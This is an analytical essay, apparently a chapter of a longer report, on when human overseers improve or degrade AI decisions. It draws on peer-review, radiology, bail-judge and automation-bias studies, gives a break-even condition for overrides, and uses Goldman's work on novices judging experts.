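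Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more in a proposal than outsiders do, and that the extra things they see are mostly faults. A proposal's promise is obvious to any medical researcher, but it may take a specialist to notice that the method won't work.

The data give little support to the idea that rivalry, rather than expertise, makes evaluators harsher on work close to their own, though some may not want a competitor to succeed. Nearly all evaluators were harsher on close work, and their scores fell steadily as closeness increased, with no sudden drop for the nearest competitors. They were no harsher on close proposals that were also highly novel, which would threaten them most. But rivalry might also increase gradually with closeness, in which case the steady fall in scores would fit either explanation.

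The experiment did not test whether the harsher scores were more accurate, because nobody knew the proposals' true quality. The indirect evidence is that ranking the 150 proposals by their closest evaluators' scores, instead of by everyone's average, moved each one by 32 places on average. When the researchers removed some of the noise from the closest evaluators' scores, the two rankings of the best proposals diverged further. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists notice subtle differences among good proposals. They may be right, but the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is more accurate.

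A harsher reviewer will usually catch more errors than a lenient one, but will also override more correct judgments. Harshness alone is therefore not a skill, and an organization could get the same effect by telling every reviewer to be stricter.

Li's NIH reviewers favored work close to their own and Boudreau's evaluators marked it down, partly because the two studies measured closeness differently. Li used citations, and a reviewer who has cited an applicant has presumably found that person's work useful. Boudreau used keyword matches, which also include rivals and people whose work the reviewer thinks is poor. The NIH reviewers also knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, while Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and did not know whose proposals they were reading. An organization can't assume that matched reviewers will be lenient or strict without knowing how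 they were matched and what they can see.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that close and distant evaluators shared a weakness in judging novel proposals. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did markedly worse. From the least to the most novel proposals, scores fell by about 2.7 points. Closeness made no significant difference to this penalty.

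The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that highly novel research may really be worse on average. If evaluators did misjudge it, replacing distant reviewers with matched ones would not have helped. Similarly, a matched overseer would understand more of an AI system's reasoning but might still reject a correct diagnosis because the system reached it in an unfamiliar way.

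### Second readings of scans

When patients move to a specialist hospital, a radiologist who concentrates on one part of the body often rereads scans that another radiologist has already reported on. A biopsy or an operation can show which of them was right. Both readers are radiologists, so studies that compare their readings test whether the subspecialty matters, which is the question that divided Michigan's judges over malpractice witnesses.

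The table combines results from *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, a study of head and neck cancer, with results from earlier studies summarized in *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* and *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review.

| Scans | Source | How often the second reading differed | How often it was right when checked |
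|---|---|---|---|
| 7,465 scans of the brain, spine or nearby areas | *Specialized second-opinion radiology review* | 7.7%, counting only clinically important differences | 84% |
| CT and MRI scans of 396 patients referred to cancer surgeons | *Specialized second-opinion radiology review* | 41% | 94% |
| Head and neck cancer | *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion* | 56%, counting changes in cancer stage | 93% of surgical cases |
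| 71 prostate MRI scans | *Added value of double reading* | 30% | Most cases |

Based on the first row, a subspecialist's second reading of 1,000 scans would produce about 77 important disagreements. If the subspecialist were right in 84 percent of them, the second reading would correct 65 reports and introduce errors into 12. Even a well-matched reviewer would make some false overrides, but about five times as many corrections.

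Many disagreements make no difference to the patient. In one of the earlier studies, second readers disagreed substantially with the original readings of 24 of 143 body scans, but doctors changed the treatment in only 3.5 percent of cases. In another, on gynecological cancers, second readings changed the care of about 20 percent of patients and spared about 7 percent an unnecessary operation. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study of breast images in which specialists disagreed with 16 percent of the original reports and found additional cancers in 4 percent of cases.

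*Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion* reports that expert second opinions on tissue examined under a microscope differed from the pathologist's first opinion in 7 to 66 percent of cases. Some changed a benign diagnosis to a malignant one, or the reverse. The range is probably so wide because the cases varied and researchers counted disagreements differently.

These studies probably exaggerate the value of matching. *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* acknowledges that doctors may not request second readings at random and that deciding whether a disagreement matters is partly subjective. Doctors presumably ask for help most often when a scan is difficult. The second reader may also know more about the patient by then, and a second look by any competent radiologist would catch some errors. A fair test would give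 half the scans to a second general radiologist instead of a specialist.

A study of 485,661 chest x-rays offers more direct evidence because it compared chest specialists with other radiologists. The two groups had the same overall rate of wrong diagnoses, but the other radiologists made more mistakes that seemed obvious. *Added value of double reading* warns of several possible biases in the study, and the specialists may have received harder cases. Still, the result is plausible because most radiologists read chest x-rays routinely, whereas many rarely have to decide how far a throat cancer has spread. Subspecialists should improve accuracy most on tasks where other members of the profession get little practice.

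### Can a short course replace years in the field?

When a reviewer from the same field isn't available, an organization can try to teach the subject to the reviewers it has. This has been tested in antitrust law, which covers mergers, monopolies and price fixing. Antitrust cases often depend on economic evidence, and the judges who hear them usually have no training in economics. In an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24 percent thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

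For decades, the Law and Economics Center at George Mason University has offered federal judges a basic course of about two and a half weeks. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) collected 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006 and checked which judges had taken the center's training before they ruled. Wright taught at the same university.

They measured the quality of the decisions by how often the parties appealed. An appeal costs money, and the parties have usually hired economists who can tell them whether the judge misunderstood the evidence. The parties appealed 22.7 percent of decisions by trained judges and 35.5 percent of decisions by untrained ones.

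More than half of that gap comes from 73 decisions by administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission, none of whom had taken the course. The parties appealed 92 percent of those decisions. Without them, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28 percent.

Baye and Wright also adjusted for the type of case, the plaintiff and the court, and they separated simple cases from complex ones, counting a case as complex if the judge's opinion contained any of 14 terms such as "econometrics" or "regression". In simple cases, trained judges had an appeal rate about 10 percentage points lower, although this result was only weakly significant after all the adjustments. In complex cases, they found no benefit from training. Judges who had written more antitrust opinions did not have significantly fewer appeals either.

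A little training thus seems to have helped in cases where the economics was simple, whereas an organization would want expert reviewers mainly for difficult cases. The judges had chosen to attend, though, so they may already have been more careful or more interested in economics. Baye and Wright also mention a study of patent appeals in which Federal Circuit judges with a technical background reversed trial judges about as often as their colleagues did.

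Appeals are also a doubtful measure of error because the appeal judges may have had the same training as the trial judge. The center had trained about 40 percent of federal judges by 1990, including 67 appeal judges. Its critics accuse it of promoting conservative, free-market economics. If they are right, a party that lost before a trained judge might not appeal because the appeal judges had learned the same economics. The appeal rate would then fall even if the training had made decisions worse. Reversals are a doubtful measure too, since appeal judges who share a trial judge's assumptions are unlikely to notice when those assumptions are wrong. Trained judges' decisions were reversed less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

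### What recusal and mixed panels can fix

Reviewers from the same field help most when a judgment depends on details that other competent people would miss, as in staging an unusual cancer. They add less to routine work. They can also favor colleagues, act on rivalries or share the field's blind spots, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Recusal, which means removing a reviewer from a case, works best against personal favoritism. The NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers, students and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. It does not bar reviewers for working on the same questions, and Li's results suggest that excluding them would do slightly more harm than good. In a very small specialty, even these rules may leave no qualified reviewers.

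Recusal is less effective when reviewers favor a way of thinking rather than a person. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied the reviews of 7,981 manuscripts at the journal PLOS ONE. They counted the co-authorship links separating reviewers from authors and found that scores were about 0.11 points higher for each link closer. They attribute this mainly to real disagreements between schools of thought rather than favors for friends. Even after excluding the author's friends, an editor would still need reviewers from more than one school.

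Rivalry is easier to limit if reviewers don't know whose work they are judging, although in a small field they can often guess. When every reviewer handles many cases, an organization can also adjust scores for how strict each one is. Boudreau and colleagues suggest also adjusting for how close the reviewer's expertise is to the work. This would stop a proposal from losing just because its reviewer was a specialist, while keeping the specialist's ranking of the proposals.

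A mixed panel is meant to use specialists' knowledge without giving them control. NIH committees already resemble one. About 30 reviewers attend an average meeting, and about two of them have cited the average applicant's work. Up to three members read an application closely and present their opinions before the whole committee discusses it and votes.

But taking away a specialist's vote would not remove the bias. In Li's model, the biased reviewer has no vote and influences the committee only through advice. The other members need enough knowledge to question that advice, which is the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe. The initial opinions also carry extra weight at the NIH, because many committees require members to explain any vote outside the range of the initial scores.

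Panel members don't always weigh one another's views by how much each person knows. Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019) quotes the summary of an experiment in which reviewers saw anonymous scores from other people and could then change their own. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24 percent less often than others, and women changed theirs 13 percent more often than men. Reviewers seldom raised very low scores. On a real panel, a famous specialist who dislikes a proposal may therefore keep a low score that colleagues have good reasons to dispute. An organization could reduce this risk by collecting scores before the discussion and asking specialists to state the facts behind their objections.

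Boudreau and colleagues found that close and distant reviewers both penalized novelty, so neither recusal nor a mixed panel would remove the penalty. They propose coaching reviewers about the problem or giving them a statistical measure of how novel each proposal is, but they did not test either remedy.

An organization may gain more from finding out which reviewers choose well than from matching reviewers more closely to the work they review. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* describes a study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, in which better committee scores went with better research later. Li's draft shows that committees differed widely. At the median committee, a standard increase in an application's quality made funding 6.3 percent more likely, compared with 13.3 percent at a committee that did better than three quarters of the others. In the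 worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. Ignoring the close permanent members would have lowered the median only from 6.3 to 4.7 percent. Some of the worst committees may have had aims that citations don't measure, such as supporting new scientists, but the NIH could learn that only by comparing their decisions with what happened afterwards.

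## How good must an overseer be before overriding an AI helps?

An AI system is easier to test than a grant committee, because an organization can run it on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Once the organization knows how often the system is right, it can work out how good an overseer must be for overrides to improve accuracy. Whether overrides help depends on how often the overseer catches the AI's mistakes and how often they override its correct decisions, and the overseer must meet a higher standard as the AI improves.

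### The break-even condition

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and a person can reverse any answer. Three numbers describe the arrangement:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.
- *s* is the overseer's catch rate.
- *f* is the overseer's false-override rate.

The AI gets a share 1 − *a* of the cases wrong. The overseer corrects a share *s* of those, which adds (1 − *a*)*s* to accuracy. The AI gets a share *a* right, and the overseer spoils a share *f* of those, which subtracts *af*. Therefore:

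change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*s* − *af*

Overriding helps only if the first term is larger than the second. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*s*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is correct 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so the overseer must be more than 4 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one. If the AI is correct 95 percent of the time, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely.

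The table shows one overseer handling 1,000 cases with four different systems. The overseer always reverses 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, a ratio of 6.

| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 95% | 19 | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

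The overseer fixes as many answers as they spoil when the system is right about 86 percent of the time. With a more accurate system, an equally careful overseer makes the results worse, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, even an overseer who caught every error would cancel out the benefit by reversing about 1 percent of the right answers.

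For yes-or-no questions, the condition means that more than half of the overrides must be right. That is why the reviewer in the earlier invented example did harm when deciding every case afresh but helped when correcting only clear errors.

An overseer can be less accurate than the AI and still help, but one who decides every case independently helps only if they are more accurate than the AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly, while human doctors manage 80 percent. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the doctors decide every case for themselves, and their mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. In 1,000 cases, they would fix 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but spoil 180 of its 900 right answers, which would bring accuracy down to their own 80 percent.

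But if the same doctors overrode DocBot only when they had strong evidence, such as a test result it hadn't seen, they might correct 20 errors and change 9 right answers to wrong ones, which would raise accuracy to 91.1 percent. To do this, they must recognize when they know better than DocBot, which is a different skill from diagnosis. They must also avoid making the same mistakes as DocBot, because a doctor misled by the same unusual case won't catch the error.

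### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even condition counts every mistake equally. If fixing a wrong answer is worth *B* and spoiling a right one costs *C*, the condition becomes:

*s*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*C*/*B*)

When the system in the table is 95 percent accurate, the overseer fixes 30 answers and spoils 95. Overriding is still worthwhile if each fix does more than about 3.2 times as much good as each spoiled answer does harm.

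In practice, the harm from an error usually depends on which answer the AI gave. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that it kills more than 30 percent of untreated patients and fewer than 10 percent of those who get appropriate treatment. Missing a clot can therefore kill the patient, while wrongly diagnosing one exposes the patient to the usually smaller risk of unnecessary blood thinners.

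If missing a clot is ten times as bad as treating one that isn't there, a radiologist should reverse the AI's "clot" only when more than 91 percent sure that there is none, but should reverse "no clot" even if the chance of a clot is just over 9 percent. A hospital that combines both kinds of answer into one catch rate and one false-override rate could easily miss that an overseer is too quick to dismiss clots.

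### Spotting an error without knowing the answer

With more than two possible answers, an overseer who rejects a wrong one must still choose a replacement. Let *r* be the chance of choosing correctly after rejecting a wrong answer. The change in accuracy is then (1 − *a*)*sr* − *af*.

The same overseer would lower the 80 percent system's accuracy if they found the right replacement only half the time. They would still notice 120 of the 200 errors, but they would fix 60 and replace the other 60 with different errors. They would also change 80 right answers to wrong ones. If each case had ten possible diagnoses and the overseer picked at random from the nine that the system hadn't chosen, they would fix only about 13 errors.

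The overseer would do better to refer doubtful cases than to replace the answers. If they sent all 200 doubted answers to a specialist who decided every one correctly, the hospital would fix 120 errors and delay 80 right answers. Delay can also do serious harm, as it might have for K, who needed nitric oxide quickly. But for an overseer with limited knowledge of the field, the power to refer a case is usually safer than the power to replace the answer.

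### Radiologists who disagreed with the machine

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites as evidence a group of radiologists who read over 32,000 scans and overrode an AI tool on roughly one in fifty of them. Nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct.

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a published study at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York that used Aidoc's software to look for pulmonary embolisms. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans. Specialists in chest imaging then examined the scans where they disagreed, and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7 percent of them.

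An earlier report by Carey, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, puts the number of disagreements at 708. Together, the two reports imply that radiologists corrected the software about 628 times and wrongly contradicted it about 80 times, which is far better than break-even. According to the earlier report, however, the researchers said at a 2024 conference that the software had been right in 23 percent of the disagreements, or 163 scans, about twice the later share. Neither account explains the change, but the radiologists did much better than break-even on both sets of figures.

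The study does not measure how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements and nobody counted the clots that both the software and the radiologist missed. Radiologists would have caught every error if there were no such clots, but only about half if there were 600. The net gain of roughly 550 correct scans is the same either way, because the radiologist's reading doesn't change the result when both miss a clot.

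"Overrode" also overstates what happened. The radiologists were reading the scans anyway and had access to the software's result, so many of the disagreements may have been between two separate readings of the same scan. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the case. A person whose only job is to approve or reject an AI's conclusion might do much worse.

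Whether an override helped depended on which way the radiologist and the software disagreed. When the software had found no clot and the radiologist reported one, the specialists agreed with the radiologist 89.8 percent of the time. Radiologists found 15 percent of all confirmed clots this way, and the software alone would have missed them. When the software had flagged a clot and the radiologist saw none, the radiologist was right 85.6 percent of the time, or about six times for every clot wrongly dismissed. If missing a clot were ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient, these dismissals would have done more harm than good. The conference figures are worse, since the software was right in 37 percent of such cases. The actual harm may be smaller, because some of the dismissed clots may have been too minor to matter.

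The World Economic Forum article also says that the judgment needed for such decisions can sharpen with experience, and that the ability to make high-stakes decisions peaks between the ages of 55 and 65. Neither account of the Northwell study compares radiologists by age or experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared radiologists by experience, using 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read before and after another hospital system introduced AI. When the AI flagged a clot, the most experienced quarter of radiologists agreed 81 percent of the time, and the other quarters agreed at similar rates, with no statistically significant differences. Agreement also did not vary with the number of scans a radiologist read.

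Individual radiologists differed far more than these groups did. Some rejected half of the AI's clot warnings, while others rejected almost none. Part of that spread is chance, because many radiologists read only a few scans. But unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have rejected or accepted too many warnings.

Across the hospital system, radiologists rejected 30 percent of clot warnings in the first year and only 12 percent by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could reflect learning or automation bias. Someone who defers to a machine more often usually makes fewer false overrides but catches fewer errors, so the change helped only if the first effect outweighed the second. For most cases, the study has no independent check of who was right, so it can't settle the question.

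### What experiments on people and AI have found

The Northwell figures are unusually favorable to people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured in *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

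The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so most of these experiments tested overriding.

One of the experiments shows the split especially clearly because it changed the task but kept the kind of participant, the screen layout and the AI's accuracy the same. The participants were online workers, not specialists.

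| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The participants spoiled 4 more answers than they fixed for every 100 hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The bird result also suggests that overseers without credentials can be useful, as long as they are good at the particular task.

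These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. The same researchers now run an analysis of experiments with generative AI, which writes text and creates images, and AI agents update it as new papers appear. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that people with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

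The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps doctors, but not that doctors improve on the AI's results. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which might reflect a difference in expertise or only that they had less reason to try hard. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI systems in it are older than those now on sale.

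When people and AI divided a task instead of both doing all of it, they improved more on people working alone and also compared better with whichever of the two was stronger alone. The researchers warn that other differences among the experiments might explain this. But the result fits the break-even condition, since an overseer who handles only the parts that the AI does badly has fewer chances to overturn a right answer.

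### Bail judges against an algorithm

Judges in one large mid-Atlantic US city decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gives them a prediction of whether each defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They can override the recommendation for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges, who overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

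The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who jails more people will see less misconduct. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the city had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

The researchers also couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could see how such defendants behaved when free. They used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if the defendants jailed by stricter judges had been released.

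On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by making their overrides at random.

All 62 judges held the same office and legal authority, so a rule requiring only that overseers be bail judges would have admitted them all. The good and bad judges had similar years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which a rule-writer might well have counted as relevant expertise. With only about six judges in the better group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

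The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The other judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing that someone else had committed a violent crime while on release.

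Judges in this city were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, a narrower aim than in many professions. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the person is caring for small children may be making a defensible choice that counts as a mistake in the study. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across types of defendant and misconduct, so such choices probably don't explain most of the gap.

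### A test for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

The better bail judges evidently had useful information that the algorithm did not. A hospital might want to know whether its doctors also have useful information that its software lacks, even if they are less accurate overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur 2023) presents a statistical test for this.

1. Find pairs of patients who look identical, or nearly so, in the data available to the algorithm.
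2. Record what the doctor predicted or decided for each patient, and what happened afterwards.
3. Measure how well the doctor's decisions fit the outcomes.
4. Swap the doctor's decisions within randomly chosen pairs, measure the fit again, and repeat this many times.
5. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped ones, conclude that the doctor knew something that was not in the data.

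Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of patients, only one needed hospital care, and a doctor admitted one patient from each pair. A doctor who had only the algorithm's information would pick the right patient about 50 times. A doctor who picked correctly 70 times would almost certainly have other information, perhaps from talking to the patients.

Alur's team applied the test to emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors must admit those who need urgent care and send the rest home, and many hospitals use a risk score to help. Decisions based on the score alone were modestly better than the doctors' own, but the doctors could still tell apart patients with identical scores. Combining the doctors' opinions with the score could therefore have beaten the score alone, but a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might have concluded that it no longer needed those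 opinions.

A doctor can pass the test even if their overrides don't help, because they may have good information about a few patients and still overrule the score for many others, as the worse bail judges did. The result also applies only to the data used in the comparison. The bleeding score uses only a few facts, and an AI system that read the whole medical record or listened to the conversation might have the doctor's extra information too. Alur also acknowledges that the test ignores how the decision might affect the outcome. An admitted patient may recover because of the treatment and then look as if they had never needed it.

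### Which rate does expertise improve?

Researchers can test how expertise affects overrides by giving people of varying experience a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 breast x-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

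The next table shows the two rates, calculated from their results. An error counts as caught here only if the radiologist gave the correct rating, so the catch rate already includes the difficulty of choosing among several answers. Since the supposed AI was right in 28 of 40 cases, overriding improved accuracy only if the ratio was above 2.3.

| Radiologists | Catch rate | False-override rate | Ratio | Accuracy (AI alone: 70%) |
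|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 71% |

Experience more than doubled the catch rate but barely changed the false-override rate. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI alone, and only slightly. If their catch and false-override rates stayed the same, their overrides would reduce the accuracy of any system that was right more than 72 percent of the time. This standard is harsh because it counts a rating one step away from the correct one as an error, even if it would not change the patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was also imaginary and made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate.

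A smaller experiment with real software comes closer to testing whether overseers need the right subspecialty. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in arteries that can burst. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy spot as an aneurysm. Each reader judged every scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart.

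Working alone, trainees rated 63 percent of the healthy spots that the AI had wrongly marked as certainly healthy, but only 23 percent when they saw the AI's marks. For qualified radiologists, the rate fell from 60 to 47 percent, a change that could have been due to chance. Neuroradiologists were no better than trainees at recognizing these spots unaided, but their rate stayed at 63 percent when they saw the AI's marks. Each group had only three readers. The neuroradiologists also had more years of practice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subspecialty from that of experience.

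The AI's marks also helped the trainees, who found 69 percent of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The neuroradiologists had little to gain, finding 94 percent alone and 97 percent with the AI. Inexperienced doctors may therefore benefit most from AI advice and also be the least suited to overseeing it.

This may explain why other studies find no clear benefit from experience. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 140 radiologists diagnosed chest x-rays with and without AI. Neither years of experience, a chest subspecialty, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted how much the AI helped them. The study measured the combined effect of correct and incorrect AI advice, so an expert who resists bad advice but learns little from good advice could show the same overall gain as a novice who follows both.

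The results for broken bones are similarly mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which combines many studies, initially found no significant difference between junior and senior clinicians working with AI, but the juniors did significantly worse after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan.

Even specialists may catch fewer errors if they see the AI's answer before forming their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which 10 breast-imaging readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' detection rate fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they examined those images less closely. When the tool marked healthy tissue,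 the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of cases, up from 21 percent without it. Overseers may therefore be better at dismissing false alarms than at finding what the AI missed.

These experiments suggest that expertise raises the catch rate, at least for people who have practiced the task. They offer little evidence that expertise lowers the false-override rate. Job titles and years of service don't reliably predict either rate, as the bail judges show.

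The false-override rate matters more as systems improve. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so lowering the false-override rate by 1 percentage point improves accuracy as much as raising the catch rate by 19 points. If the mammography radiologists kept the same two rates while overseeing such a system, the very experienced group would correct about 13 more errors per 1,000 cases than the inexperienced group. It would also wrongly override about 25 fewer right answers, although its false-override rate was only 2.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. An organization that chooses overseers for their ability to find mistakes may therefore be selecting for the less important skill.

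Experts may be reluctant to accept a machine's correct answer when they would have answered differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. More knowledge could make this worse by helping experts think of reasons to disagree, or it could help them recognize when the AI is right. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

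No published trial seems to have measured both rates for specialists and non-specialists overseeing the best models of late 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it found had directly tested whether fluent generative models make automation bias worse. Experts' catch rates may also be lower than in the older experiments, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Gaube and colleagues note that catching an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability. Dratsch's team chose its 12 errors deliberately, and nobody knows whether the very experienced radiologists would have caught 45 percent of the mistakes that a far more accurate system makes on its own.

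## Can tools replace the expertise an overseer lacks?

When even experienced specialists miss an AI system's mistakes, an organization can try giving its overseers better tools instead of looking for more capable people. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Philosophers had already studied a similar problem with human experts.

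### Goldman's novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and has no time to become an expert. Most of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts must be blind. Goldman is less pessimistic and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

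1. the arguments that each expert makes, including replies to the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including credentials
4. signs of interests or biases
5. the experts' track records

Novices can learn something from arguments they can't follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts that as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies because a well-coached witness can give them. Even a complete set of replies is weak evidence when it comes from an AI, since a language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection whether or not its conclusion is right.

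Agreement is also less informative than it looks. Goldman measures its strength with a ratio: how likely the experts would be to accept a claim if it were true, divided by how likely they would be to accept it if it were false. For a claim *H* and two experts, *X* and *Y*, who both accept it, the ratio is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The second bracket compares how often *Y* agrees with *X* when *X* is right and when *X* is wrong. If *Y* agrees equally often either way, the bracket equals 1 and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand disciples are no better evidence than the guru alone.

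An overseer who gets the same answer from three AI systems may learn little more than from one, because systems trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system reports a blood clot in 90 percent of patients who have one and 10 percent of those who don't, and a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a clot. If the system reports one, the odds that the patient has a clot rise to 9 to 1. If a second system with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes also reports a clot, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But if both systems were trained on similar data, the second might also report a clot in 95 percent of the cases where the first did so correctly and 80 percent of those where it did so falsely. The odds would then be less than 11 to 1.

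Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions doesn't always hold. It could fail, for instance, if the disciples had good reasons for choosing their guru, because their number would then be evidence of the guru's reliability. Copies of an AI model have not chosen anything, so this exception doesn't apply to them, but it might apply to hospitals. If twenty hospitals each tested several systems and adopted the same one, a twenty-first would have some reason to trust it.

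An AI system's credentials are harder to interpret than a person's. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has also spent years with patients, and the exam's designers assume this. An AI system can pass the same exam without any of the other abilities that people who pass it normally have.

As for interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the papers with nonprofit funding and 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. AI developers have a similar interest in good results when they test their own products. A novice can usually find out who ran a test, but not what behavior the developer rewarded in training.

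Track records are the best substitute for an overseer's missing expertise. Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best source of evidence because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly can therefore prove their expertise to people who know no astronomy. Goldman admits that jurors have no chance to look up the records of the experts who testify, but a hospital can test an AI system on thousands of old cases.

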